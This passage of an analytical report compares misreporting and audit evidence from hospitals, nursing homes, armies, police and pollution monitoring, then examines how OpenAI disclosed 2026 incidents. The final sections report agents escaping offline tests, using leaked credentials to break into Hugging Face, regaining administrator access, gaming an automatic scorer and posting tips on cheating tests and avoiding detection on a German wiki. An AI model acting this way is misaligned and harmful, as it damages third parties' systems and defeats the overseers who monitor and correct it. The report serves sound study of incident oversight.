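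HHS OIG took the fall in the share of events that hospitals did not capture, from 86% to 49%, as a sign of improvement. That comparison is generous because the 49% leaves out unclear cases. The share that hospitals had definitely captured rose from 14% to 35%, and it would be 51% if they had captured every unclear case. The later review also counted events in "other surveillance systems". Reviews of medical records had flagged more than half of the events captured in that review, whereas nurses had reported 31 of the 40 captured in the earlier study. Hospitals may have become better at searching their records without staff becoming more willing to report.

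### Events that the hospital already knew about

Looking only at events that an organisation has already recorded is the clearest way to separate failure to report from failure to detect. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 patient harm events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and the hospitals had reported 5.

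In an earlier review, *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported only 3 of the 293 events from 2008 to state systems, although state rules required them to report 35. OIG thought hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events rather than knowingly withheld them. The 2025 result shows that better detection alone would not have fixed the underreporting.

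The sample is very small: treated as a simple random sample, fifteen events are compatible with a true reporting rate from about 15% to 58%. The investigators also counted "don't know" as not reported, so some of the ten events counted as unreported may have been reported.

Confusion probably explains part of the gap. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The mistake benefited the hospital, as the relabelled errors at Dallas/Fort Worth benefited the controllers' managers, but one case is not enough to establish a motive.

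HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used a much larger sample and an event that is hard to overlook. When a nursing home resident goes into hospital, the home must complete an assessment that records any fall and how badly it hurt the resident. The hospital separately bills Medicare for treating the injury and has no obvious reason to protect the home. Investigators matched the two sets of records for the year to June 2023 and found that homes had left 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay out of their assessments.

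The government uses these assessments to calculate the fall rates it publishes to help families choose a home. The homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported their falls. Leaving out falls lowers a home's rate whatever the reason for the omission, so this pattern does not prove that homes manipulated their scores.

Commercial pressure explains other parts of the data less well. For-profit homes omitted 45% of falls, compared with 39% at nonprofit homes and 33% at government homes, as commercial pressure would predict. But only the fall rate for long-stay residents counts towards a home's overall star rating, and homes omitted 27% of those residents' falls, compared with 54% for short-stay residents. If homes were mainly protecting their ratings, they should have omitted a larger share of falls among long-stay residents. Perhaps staff know short-stay residents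 less well, or do not update an assessment when the hospital finds a fracture. HHS OIG did not investigate the reasons.

By contrast, staff at the hospitals in the 2012 review had reported every fall in the sample to their internal systems, and those reports did not go into a published score. But hospitals had also made falls a focus of their safety work, so the comparison only weakly supports Campbell's law.

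### Asking those who gave the orders

In September 1974, Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, mailed a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had served in Vietnam. According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, it had 60 items and the generals had commanded there between 1965 and 1972. Old Hickory's Weblog's *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) gives the response rate as 64% and the publisher's description at World of Books gives 67%, both high for a postal survey on an embarrassing subject.

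Two accounts differ on how the generals described the body count. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds of them called it "often inflated". In the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard recalls that 61% said it was "grossly exaggerated". The first phrase describes how often units inflated the count and the second by how much, but neither gives the share of reports that were false.

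If 64% of the 173 generals replied and 61% of those thought the count was inflated, that is about 68 generals. The share among all 173 could be as low as 39%, if everyone who did not reply disagreed, or as high as 75%, if they all agreed.

Memory could have biased the answers in either direction. By 1974 the body count had a bad reputation, so a general might have remembered being more sceptical than he was at the time. He could also blame other commanders without admitting anything about his own reports. But these men were criticising an institution they had helped to run, which makes their answers more believable than the same criticism from an opponent of the war.

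Their comments are more useful than the percentage as evidence of why units inflated the count. One general wrote that many commanders had made false reports to avoid losing their commands. According to the obituary, Kinnard also overheard a colonel remark that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find and a general reply that brigade commanders weren't. His reply was a threat, but not an order to falsify anything.

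Inflated reports may not have made the overall total too high, because many enemy soldiers died where nobody could count them. The generals were judging the reports they saw, so their answers cannot establish how many people died.

### Police managers and crime figures

*The Crime Numbers Game* (2012), by former New York police captain John Eterno and criminologist Eli Silverman, examines Compstat, a system the New York police introduced in 1994 under which senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their latest crime figures. In 2008 Eterno and Silverman sent a survey to about 1,200 retired officers of the rank of captain and above, and 491 (roughly 41%) replied. More than 100 of them knew of changes to crime reports that they considered unethical.

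Interviewees said that some commanders looked up stolen goods online to find a lower price than the victim had given. The headline figures included thefts only if they were felonies, which meant the goods were worth more than $1,000, so a lower price could remove a theft from the count.

With a response rate of 41%, self-selection could have a large effect. Suppose that 20% of 1,200 managers know of manipulation, and that 70% of those who know reply because the subject matters to them, while only 34% of the others do. About 494 managers would reply, and 34% of them would report manipulation, which overstates the true share by more than two-thirds.

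The survey's most informative comparison is between managers who worked under Compstat and those who retired before it. The Compstat group remembered more pressure to reduce recorded crime and less demand for accurate figures. Both groups chose whether to reply, so self-selection is less likely to explain the difference, unless Compstat left its managers with more grievances.

A large share of managers can also know of manipulation when few reports are false. If staff in a police department alter one report in 200, and each manager sees 200 reports closely enough to notice alterations, about 63% of managers will come across at least one. The share is almost the same if staff alter one report in 20, ten times as many, and each manager sees only 20. The survey therefore cannot distinguish between these two departments.

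The police department disputed the survey's implications. The commissioner had meanwhile appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors. It reported in 2013 that the department's own audits found errors in only a small share of crime reports. But the errors tended to make crimes look less serious, and the committee thought they could noticeably affect some crime rates. These findings were consistent with what the managers described, but did not suggest that most reports were false.

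### Reports that nobody could complete honestly

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), who both taught at the US Army War College, studied false reporting in the Army. They interviewed officers in discussion groups rather than using a questionnaire, as their colleague Allen explains in *Army's paradox*. They concluded that the Army imposes more requirements than units can meet, and that officers routinely certify compliance anyway.

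Part of this argument rests on arithmetic rather than on the honesty of people in a discussion group. Wong calculated in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. A commander who reports completing all of it must be wrong about at least 41 days, unless some sessions satisfy two requirements at once. The superior who receives the report can do the same subtraction, which suggests that both know the report is unreliable.

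Most of the officers' examples concern paperwork such as training records, but at least one concerns an incident. After a roadside bomb exploded, an officer changed the recorded distance between the blast and a soldier so that superiors would not order the soldier's evacuation for a possible brain injury in the middle of a handover between units. War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* highlights the phrase "ethically numb", which Wong and Gerras used for leaders who had grown accustomed to such reports. This resembles the normalization of deviance, except that the officers knew the entries were false.

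Group discussions help draw out admissions because one officer's story makes the next easier to tell, but hearing others' stories can also lead people to agree with a view they only half share. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or estimate the proportion of false reports. Their study shows that false reporting was familiar to officers in many parts of the Army, but an officer who casually certifies an online training course may still report a shooting accurately.

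### Breaches that leave no written findings

Sometimes the document a researcher would need for a comparison was never written. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. They asked how companies use legal privilege, which lets a client withhold from an opponent material prepared for a lawsuit and certain communications with lawyers.

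After a breach, a company often calls a law firm first, and the law firm hires the forensic investigators. Putting the lawyers in charge strengthens the company's claim that the investigators' findings are privileged. Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators not to make recommendations, limited who could see the findings, or asked for no written report, in which case the investigators explained by telephone what had gone wrong.

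In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. A company that wants to keep its findings out of court therefore has a reason to make the inquiry less useful for other purposes. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, by contrast, the railroad wanted the court to admit its report.

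A company can avoid written findings without lying, and it may still notify everyone the law requires. But its engineers may never learn the full cause, and a regulator who investigates later has no internal draft to compare with the public account. The interviews cannot show how many companies do this. Forensic investigators also have a commercial reason to complain about lawyers who restrict their work, though Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods heard about the practice from several professions.

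Insurers could counter the pressure to misreport incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent. Companies might resist if a court could later order them to disclose the report.

### What the percentages count

Record comparisons and surveys both suggest that inaccurate reporting can be common, and that much of it needs no explicit order. The police managers' answers and the Chinese death counts both suggest that reporting is less accurate where a number affects careers. The two kinds of evidence differ more on motive. Administrators explaining missing hospital reports mostly mentioned confusion and habit, while generals and police managers mentioned pressure. Hospitals and armed services may really differ in this way, or the answers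 may depend on whom the researchers asked, since the administrators still worked for the hospitals and the police managers had retired.

The percentages themselves cannot go on one scale, because they are shares of different things.

| Source | What the figure is a share of | What is missing for a rate of deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, hospitals, 2012 | Harmful events: 86% not captured | How many of these events staff had recognised as incidents |
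| HHS OIG, outside reporting, 2025 | Known events with a duty to report: 10 of 15 not reported | How many hospitals had misread the rules |
| HHS OIG, nursing homes, 2025 | Serious falls: 43% not reported | Whether staff knew about the fall and the injury |
| Kinnard, generals | People who replied: 61% thought counts inflated | How many reports each had in mind, and how far off they were |
| Eterno and Silverman, police managers | People who replied: more than 100 of 491 knew of unethical changes | How many reports anyone had changed |

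Fisman and Wang, Wong and Gerras, and the study of privilege are not in the table because none of them estimated such a share.

### Why the rates do not transfer to AI developers

Misreporting rates vary too much within one industry to be applied to another. Nursing homes in South Dakota left out 21% of serious falls and those in Washington, DC, left out 64%, although both groups filled in the same federal form in the same year. There are far fewer AI developers than nursing homes, so one company's reporting practices could largely determine any industry average.

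To detect incidents, a hospital relies largely on nurses noticing that something has gone wrong, while an AI developer can have software record every command an agent runs. This could make the developer's reports more complete than the hospital's, or less complete if nobody reads the logs.

The hospital reviews were possible because outsiders could draw a random sample of patients and read their charts. The charts belonged to the hospitals, so an organisation's own records can be useful if outsiders can see them. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to let outsiders read a random sample of complete logs from agents' runs. Reviewers would still miss whatever those logs left out, as the laboratory's monitor missed the network traffic in the invented case.

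Suppose an AI developer reports six incidents. If it reported 14% of its incidents, as the hospitals did in 2012, about 43 occurred. If it reported as completely as South Dakota's nursing homes, about eight occurred. An analyst would need evidence about the developer's own records to choose between these estimates.

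## Trials of audits and independent measurement

Regulators need to know what would stop people from misreporting, as well as how often they do it. Researchers have tested safeguards in only a few settings, mostly with pollution readings, which are convenient because someone else can repeat them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily, with each factory choosing and paying its own auditor. Auditors visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of its pipes and boiler chimneys, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

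The scheme's rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements and making up the results. The board thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the court to scrap the audits because the board never followed them up.

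Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also had staff from engineering colleges carry out back-checks, arriving unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the same spots. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

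Near the end of the trial, the back-checkers also visited plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect to be checked. The two sets of readings differed most for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit, and 7% above it. The back-checkers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Bunching below a limit can have innocent causes, since plants may clean up just enough to comply, or a regulator may set the limit where most plants already are. In Gujarat, unlike with the Chinese death counts, a second measurement could rule out these causes, because the back-checkers' readings did not bunch. The back-checkers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. Since auditors have no reason to hide a client's good result, this suggests that some invented a figure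 just under the limit because it was cheaper than measuring.

For the eight water and air pollutants together, the new system removed most of the false reports of compliance.

| Plants | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Under the new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

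The gap shrank by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's readings across the two systems gave much the same result. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. Incompetence can't explain this difference, and the new system can't have worked merely by attracting better firms, because the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it and who might check its work.

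About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The board's records suggest this was because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off power, compared with fewer than 10% when it was below one and a half times the limit. The estimated effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

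### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. The trial therefore cannot show what random assignment or back-checks would do alone.

The effect of each part also depends on the others. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor can keep the fee and make up the readings. If the plant chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work, even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee is too low to cover laboratory tests still has a reason to skip them. So even if researchers measured each part alone, the sum of the effects would probably differ from the effect of the whole package.

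There is weaker evidence about two parts of the new system, the pay for accuracy and the back-checks. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. The pay may have caused the rise, but it began at all these plants at the same time, so something else that changed for them that season could also explain it. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise back-check on one of their clients, although the results did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

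The package made no clear difference to whether plants filed audits, and roughly 30% in each group filed none. Some of these plants had closed or believed they were exempt, but others apparently preferred to risk the penalty. Duflo and colleagues also measured only two years, and warned that the effect might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt part of the package tested in the trial. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, they bar auditors with financial ties to a project and assign audits at random. The rules leave auditors' payment to later government guidelines.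 Because the trial tested the measures only as a package, it provides little evidence of how well random assignment will work if plants keep paying their auditors directly.

### When auditors believe their own bias

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their figures were false. Auditors can also favour a client without knowing it, and the evidence on rewards is less encouraging for this unconscious bias.

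Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest and only just statistically significant. But the auditors had no real client to please, and they had reason to be on guard because the title on their consent form mentioned auditor bias and they had all recently joined from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

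Two further experiments tested whether rewarding accuracy would remove the bias. Each put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

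The bias persisted in the first of these experiments, where sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing by helping their clients, were not significantly less biased than those with a share in the outcome or a hope of future business. When the experimenters repeated the exercise with flat fees for everyone, the averages were $16.5 million for sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for buyers' advisers. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased, but that difference could be due to chance.

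The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the repeat, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

The reward was only a few dollars, and a larger one might have made people try harder. With only 56 advisers split among three pay schemes, the experimenters could also have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, the results need not conflict with those from Gujarat. An auditor who knowingly writes 140 for a chimney emitting 300 can report the true figure once honesty pays better, but an adviser who sincerely thinks the company is worth $17 million isn't lying, and a reward for accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the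 estimate.

As with the Gujarat auditors, someone other than the client chose and paid the flat-fee advisers. The advisers were still not neutral, probably because their task was to help one side. Independent payment may therefore do little to make an investigator neutral if they have first worked as the company's adviser.

### Automated air monitors in China

A government can remove people's control over reporting instead of giving them better reasons to report honestly. China did this when it automated its air pollution monitors. Before that, cities reported their own air quality with little oversight.

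*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels immediately rose by 35% and stayed up. If the automated readings were right, the earlier ones had been about 26% too low on average. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that inaccurate figures had led people to protect themselves less.

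At the time, China also set new pollution targets, adopted a new air quality index and built a national network of about 1,500 stations. These changes could alter the air over months, but they are unlikely to explain a jump on the day each city switched, since the dates differed. A more serious difficulty is that the equipment changed along with the people running it, so the old readings might have been low partly because the instruments or the sampling were poor. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities, but poor cities may also have had worse equipment. The 35% jump is good evidence that the old figures were too low, but weaker evidence of how much of the error was deliberate.

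Automation did not end the problem, because local environmental bureaus still ran the stations and could interfere with the equipment. In late 2016, the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it had selected. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought significantly more services from whichever firm ran the stations in their city. After these contracts, pollution readings at the stations fell, but satellite measurements did not. Tirole's model of collusion would predict this, with contracts in place of bribes. By a rough estimate, the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's pollution improvements in the affected cities.

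The pattern has other possible explanations. In a discussion of the paper, Yang (2026) pointed out that the satellite data average over areas about 10 kilometres across. A city could move polluting businesses a few kilometres away from a station, which would lower the station's reading without changing the satellite's. It might also hire the firm already working there because that is easier. Yang suggested that the reform may have helped even if there was collusion, because a local government now had to pay for manipulation that had been free.

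Tampering is better established in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province. According to Yang, people blocked the air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and switched equipment off at night, which cut the readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the outside firm.

Even a monitor whose readings cannot be falsified can mislead if it is turned off on polluted days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, and found that it took readings 33% less often on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The pattern suggests deliberate shutdowns, though it does not show who ordered them.

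### Crime records in England and Wales

Crimes are harder to audit than chimney emissions because an inspector can't observe a crime again. For *Crime-recording* (2014), HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, instead examined the records of all 43 forces. Inspectors took more than 8,000 reports that the police had received between November 2012 and October 2013 and checked whether officers had recorded each crime as the rules required.

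The inspectorate announced in *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* that officers had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year across the country. The share was 26% for sexual offences, HuffPost UK reported, and about a third for violence. In one case, social services told a force that a father had hit his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon and bruised him, but the force recorded no crime. Inspectors also reviewed more than 3,000 decisions to cancel a recorded crime. According to Channel 4 (2014), 20% of these decisions were wrong, including 200 that concerned rapes.

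The causes seem to have been mixed, and an audit of this kind can measure errors well without establishing the motives behind them. In its interim report, HMIC blamed poor knowledge of the rules, inadequate training and weak supervision. The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog* reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a systematic cover-up. But Public Sector Executive reported that in the inspectorate's survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who made recording decisions mentioned performance and other pressures.

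The 19% figure also can't show on its own whether auditing improves the records, because it is only a baseline. The inspectorate examined every force, leaving none for comparison. The police were also already under scrutiny. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* recounts that James Patrick, a London officer, alleged in 2013 that colleagues manipulated the figures, and that the UK Statistics Authority ruled in January 2014 that police crime data no longer met the standard for official statistics. If recording improved after 2014, the inspection, the ruling and the publicity could each have contributed.

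More accurate recording would also make the headline figures look worse. If police who had failed to record 19% of reported crimes began to record them all, recorded crime would rise by 23%, even if no more crimes took place. Something similar happened in the Chinese cities, where official air quality worsened overnight. Officials judged on such figures have a reason to resist accurate measurement, unless their superiors agree beforehand to expect a jump.

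### Incidents that nobody can measure again

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a chimney that was smoking at the first test was usually still smoking ten days later. Most AI incidents don't persist in this way. In the invented case, an outsider could repeat the 400 test runs, but even with the same agent and surroundings, chance alone would typically produce anything from 2 to 11 log-ins instead of 6. Repeating the runs would help to expose a laboratory that claimed the agent never made such log-ins, but it couldn't show whether the original number was 6 or 9, or whether anyone copied the customer table.

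The crime audit is a better model for such events because the inspectors checked the records rather than the events themselves. An outsider could do the same at the laboratory by drawing a random sample of tickets marked "test environment fault" and reading the original logs behind each one. This method should work well there as long as the laboratory keeps the logs and does not choose the sample.

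A random audit needs a large sample if hidden incidents are rare. The police failed to record about one crime in five, so even a small sample would have turned up some. If one fault ticket in 200 conceals a real intrusion, an auditor has to read nearly 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Looking first at tickets that mention outside servers would find intrusions faster, but would not give a fair estimate of the overall rate.

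Automatic recording should also work in AI laboratories for anything a machine can count, such as network connections. The Chinese and American cases suggest that outsiders need to check for missing data as well as false entries, and that whoever runs the recording should not depend on the laboratory for other work. Even with a complete log, people must still decide whether an agent's use of a stranger's password counts as unauthorised access, and work out why the agent did it.

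Accounts of an incident's cause and seriousness are judgements, and the evidence for them is often ambiguous. The bias that Moore and colleagues found in deliberately ambiguous cases is therefore probably more relevant to complex incidents than to pollution readings. Their experiments used short invented cases and small stakes, so the size of the bias in a real inquiry is unknown.

Paying for accuracy seems the least transferable part of the Gujarat package. It requires a true value to compare with the report, and the cause of a single complicated incident has no such value. If investigators were instead paid more for agreeing with a second team, they would have an incentive to guess what that team was likely to think. Paying for accuracy could still work for routine tasks with a checkable answer, such as counting log-ins in a sample of runs.

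Having an outsider choose and pay the auditor ought to help with complex incidents too, but there is little reason to expect another 80% fall in false reports. A Gujarat auditor could inspect a plant in a day, and dozens of certified firms were available. Someone investigating an AI agent may need weeks just to understand the systems involved. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors must first learn a client's affairs. But longer assignments also make collusion easier.

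The fall in pollution, unlike the gain in honesty, depended on the regulator's penalties. If nobody penalises an AI developer for what an accurate incident report reveals, better reports may not change its conduct much.

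## How AI developers reported their incidents in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers faced the same choices as the invented laboratory, because their agents had got into other people's computer systems. The best-known cases involved OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Since May, another group of its agents had been filling DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, with messages to each other. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

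OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but the other two incidents came out much more slowly.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told the affected party | Who told the public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI its own part on 21 July |
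| DseWiki | From May | Disputed: June, or some weeks before 4 September | No known date | Outside researchers and Reuters on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | Public by 13 October |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they left each other messages in a shared file store, got onto the internet, and used leaked credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face as customers on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

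On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

This was a fast response, and the enquiry on 17 July suggests that the people who made it did not know OpenAI was responsible. But other staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should have been offline. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test that later led to the attack, and also found the message board. The on-call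 staff advised that the test could continue.

On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the file store and put it out of action, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI wrote that in early July the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders had identified it on 27 June, so this can be true only if their finding did not reach those leaders in the following eight days. That is plausible, since at the Gulf of Tonkin and in Kabul, too, someone had better information than the people repeating the official account. If so, detection had worked by late June, and the failure came when staff had to decide how serious the alert was and whom to tell.

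The on-call staff may have made an honest mistake. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what the test requires, so the activity behind the alert could easily have looked normal. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly described the company as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

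The table of key technical events at the end of OpenAI's report includes the discoveries of 5 and 19 July but leaves out the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert, which appear only in the body of the report. The timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary OpenAI published the same day, also leaves out both, although the summary's text mentions the May sighting. Most entries in the two timelines describe what the agents did, which may fully explain the omissions. Still, a reader who relied on the timelines would think that OpenAI's staff had no warning until July.

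### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI released its account in instalments. It published the first on 21 July and described the findings as preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). It followed with updates on 28 and 29 July, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the technical report three weeks later.

| Subject | 21 July | 28–29 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model | A "pre-release" model, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's released model | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | The same, but a different unreleased model had attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
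| The agents' aim | To get the test's solutions | Not revised | Most agents already had an answer and were trying to satisfy the automatic scorer |
| Other services | None named as victims | Accounts on four other services | Agents had also exploited an application on one outside platform |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | None mentioned | The sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June and the incident of 5 July |

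OpenAI's early account of the agents' aim looks like an honest error. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" pointed to agents fixated on finding a solution to the test, which was too confident for a day-old inquiry. Identifying their actual aim required reading a lot of their recorded reasoning. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The correction didn't obviously help OpenAI, since agents trying to fool a scorer are hardly more reassuring than agents looking for answers.

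The change from "pre-release model" to "research prototype" mattered commercially, because customers could have taken the original phrase to mean OpenAI's next product. On 28 July, OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report doesn't contradict this, but it does reveal that a model from the same family as Astra, the product OpenAI was about to launch, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own file store on 19 July. OpenAI added that this model's later training had differed from Astra's. The July statement was accurate about Hugging Face, but a customer who wanted to know whether models related to Astra had misbehaved would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

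Another sentence in OpenAI's 21 July statement was true but easy to misread. Immediately after describing how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had discovered activity on OpenAI's own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A careful reader could have worked this out, because the statement also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side.

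OpenAI faced pressure from its own industry to give more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still going on. A few days later, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its own detailed technical account four weeks after Hugging Face did. Hugging Face had only its own side to explain, and OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report. But Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, as it left out code and the instructions that researchers had given the agents.

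The public learned in August, from a Black Hat talk reported by Fortune (2026), that the agents had been passing messages for months before the attack. The missed alert became public only on 26 August, so some of the facts most embarrassing to OpenAI's staff were among the last to appear. A company managing its reputation would release them in that order, but an honest company might too, if its investigators began with the attack and worked backwards. That explanation fits the 5 July incident less well, because responders had opened a security case on it two weeks before the first public statement and could presumably have looked it up.

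### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

Nobody outside OpenAI has established when its staff first learned what its agents were doing on DseWiki.

Researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, many of them tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. The site had previously received about 20 edits in a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator began deleting the pages in June. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* described visits that month from internet addresses associated with OpenAI, after which the agents posted far less. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and stopped it. That inference is reasonable, but the addresses don't show who read the pages, what they understood or whether they told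 anyone senior.

Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident some weeks before 4 September and had kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such activity. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also argued that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in the report on it.

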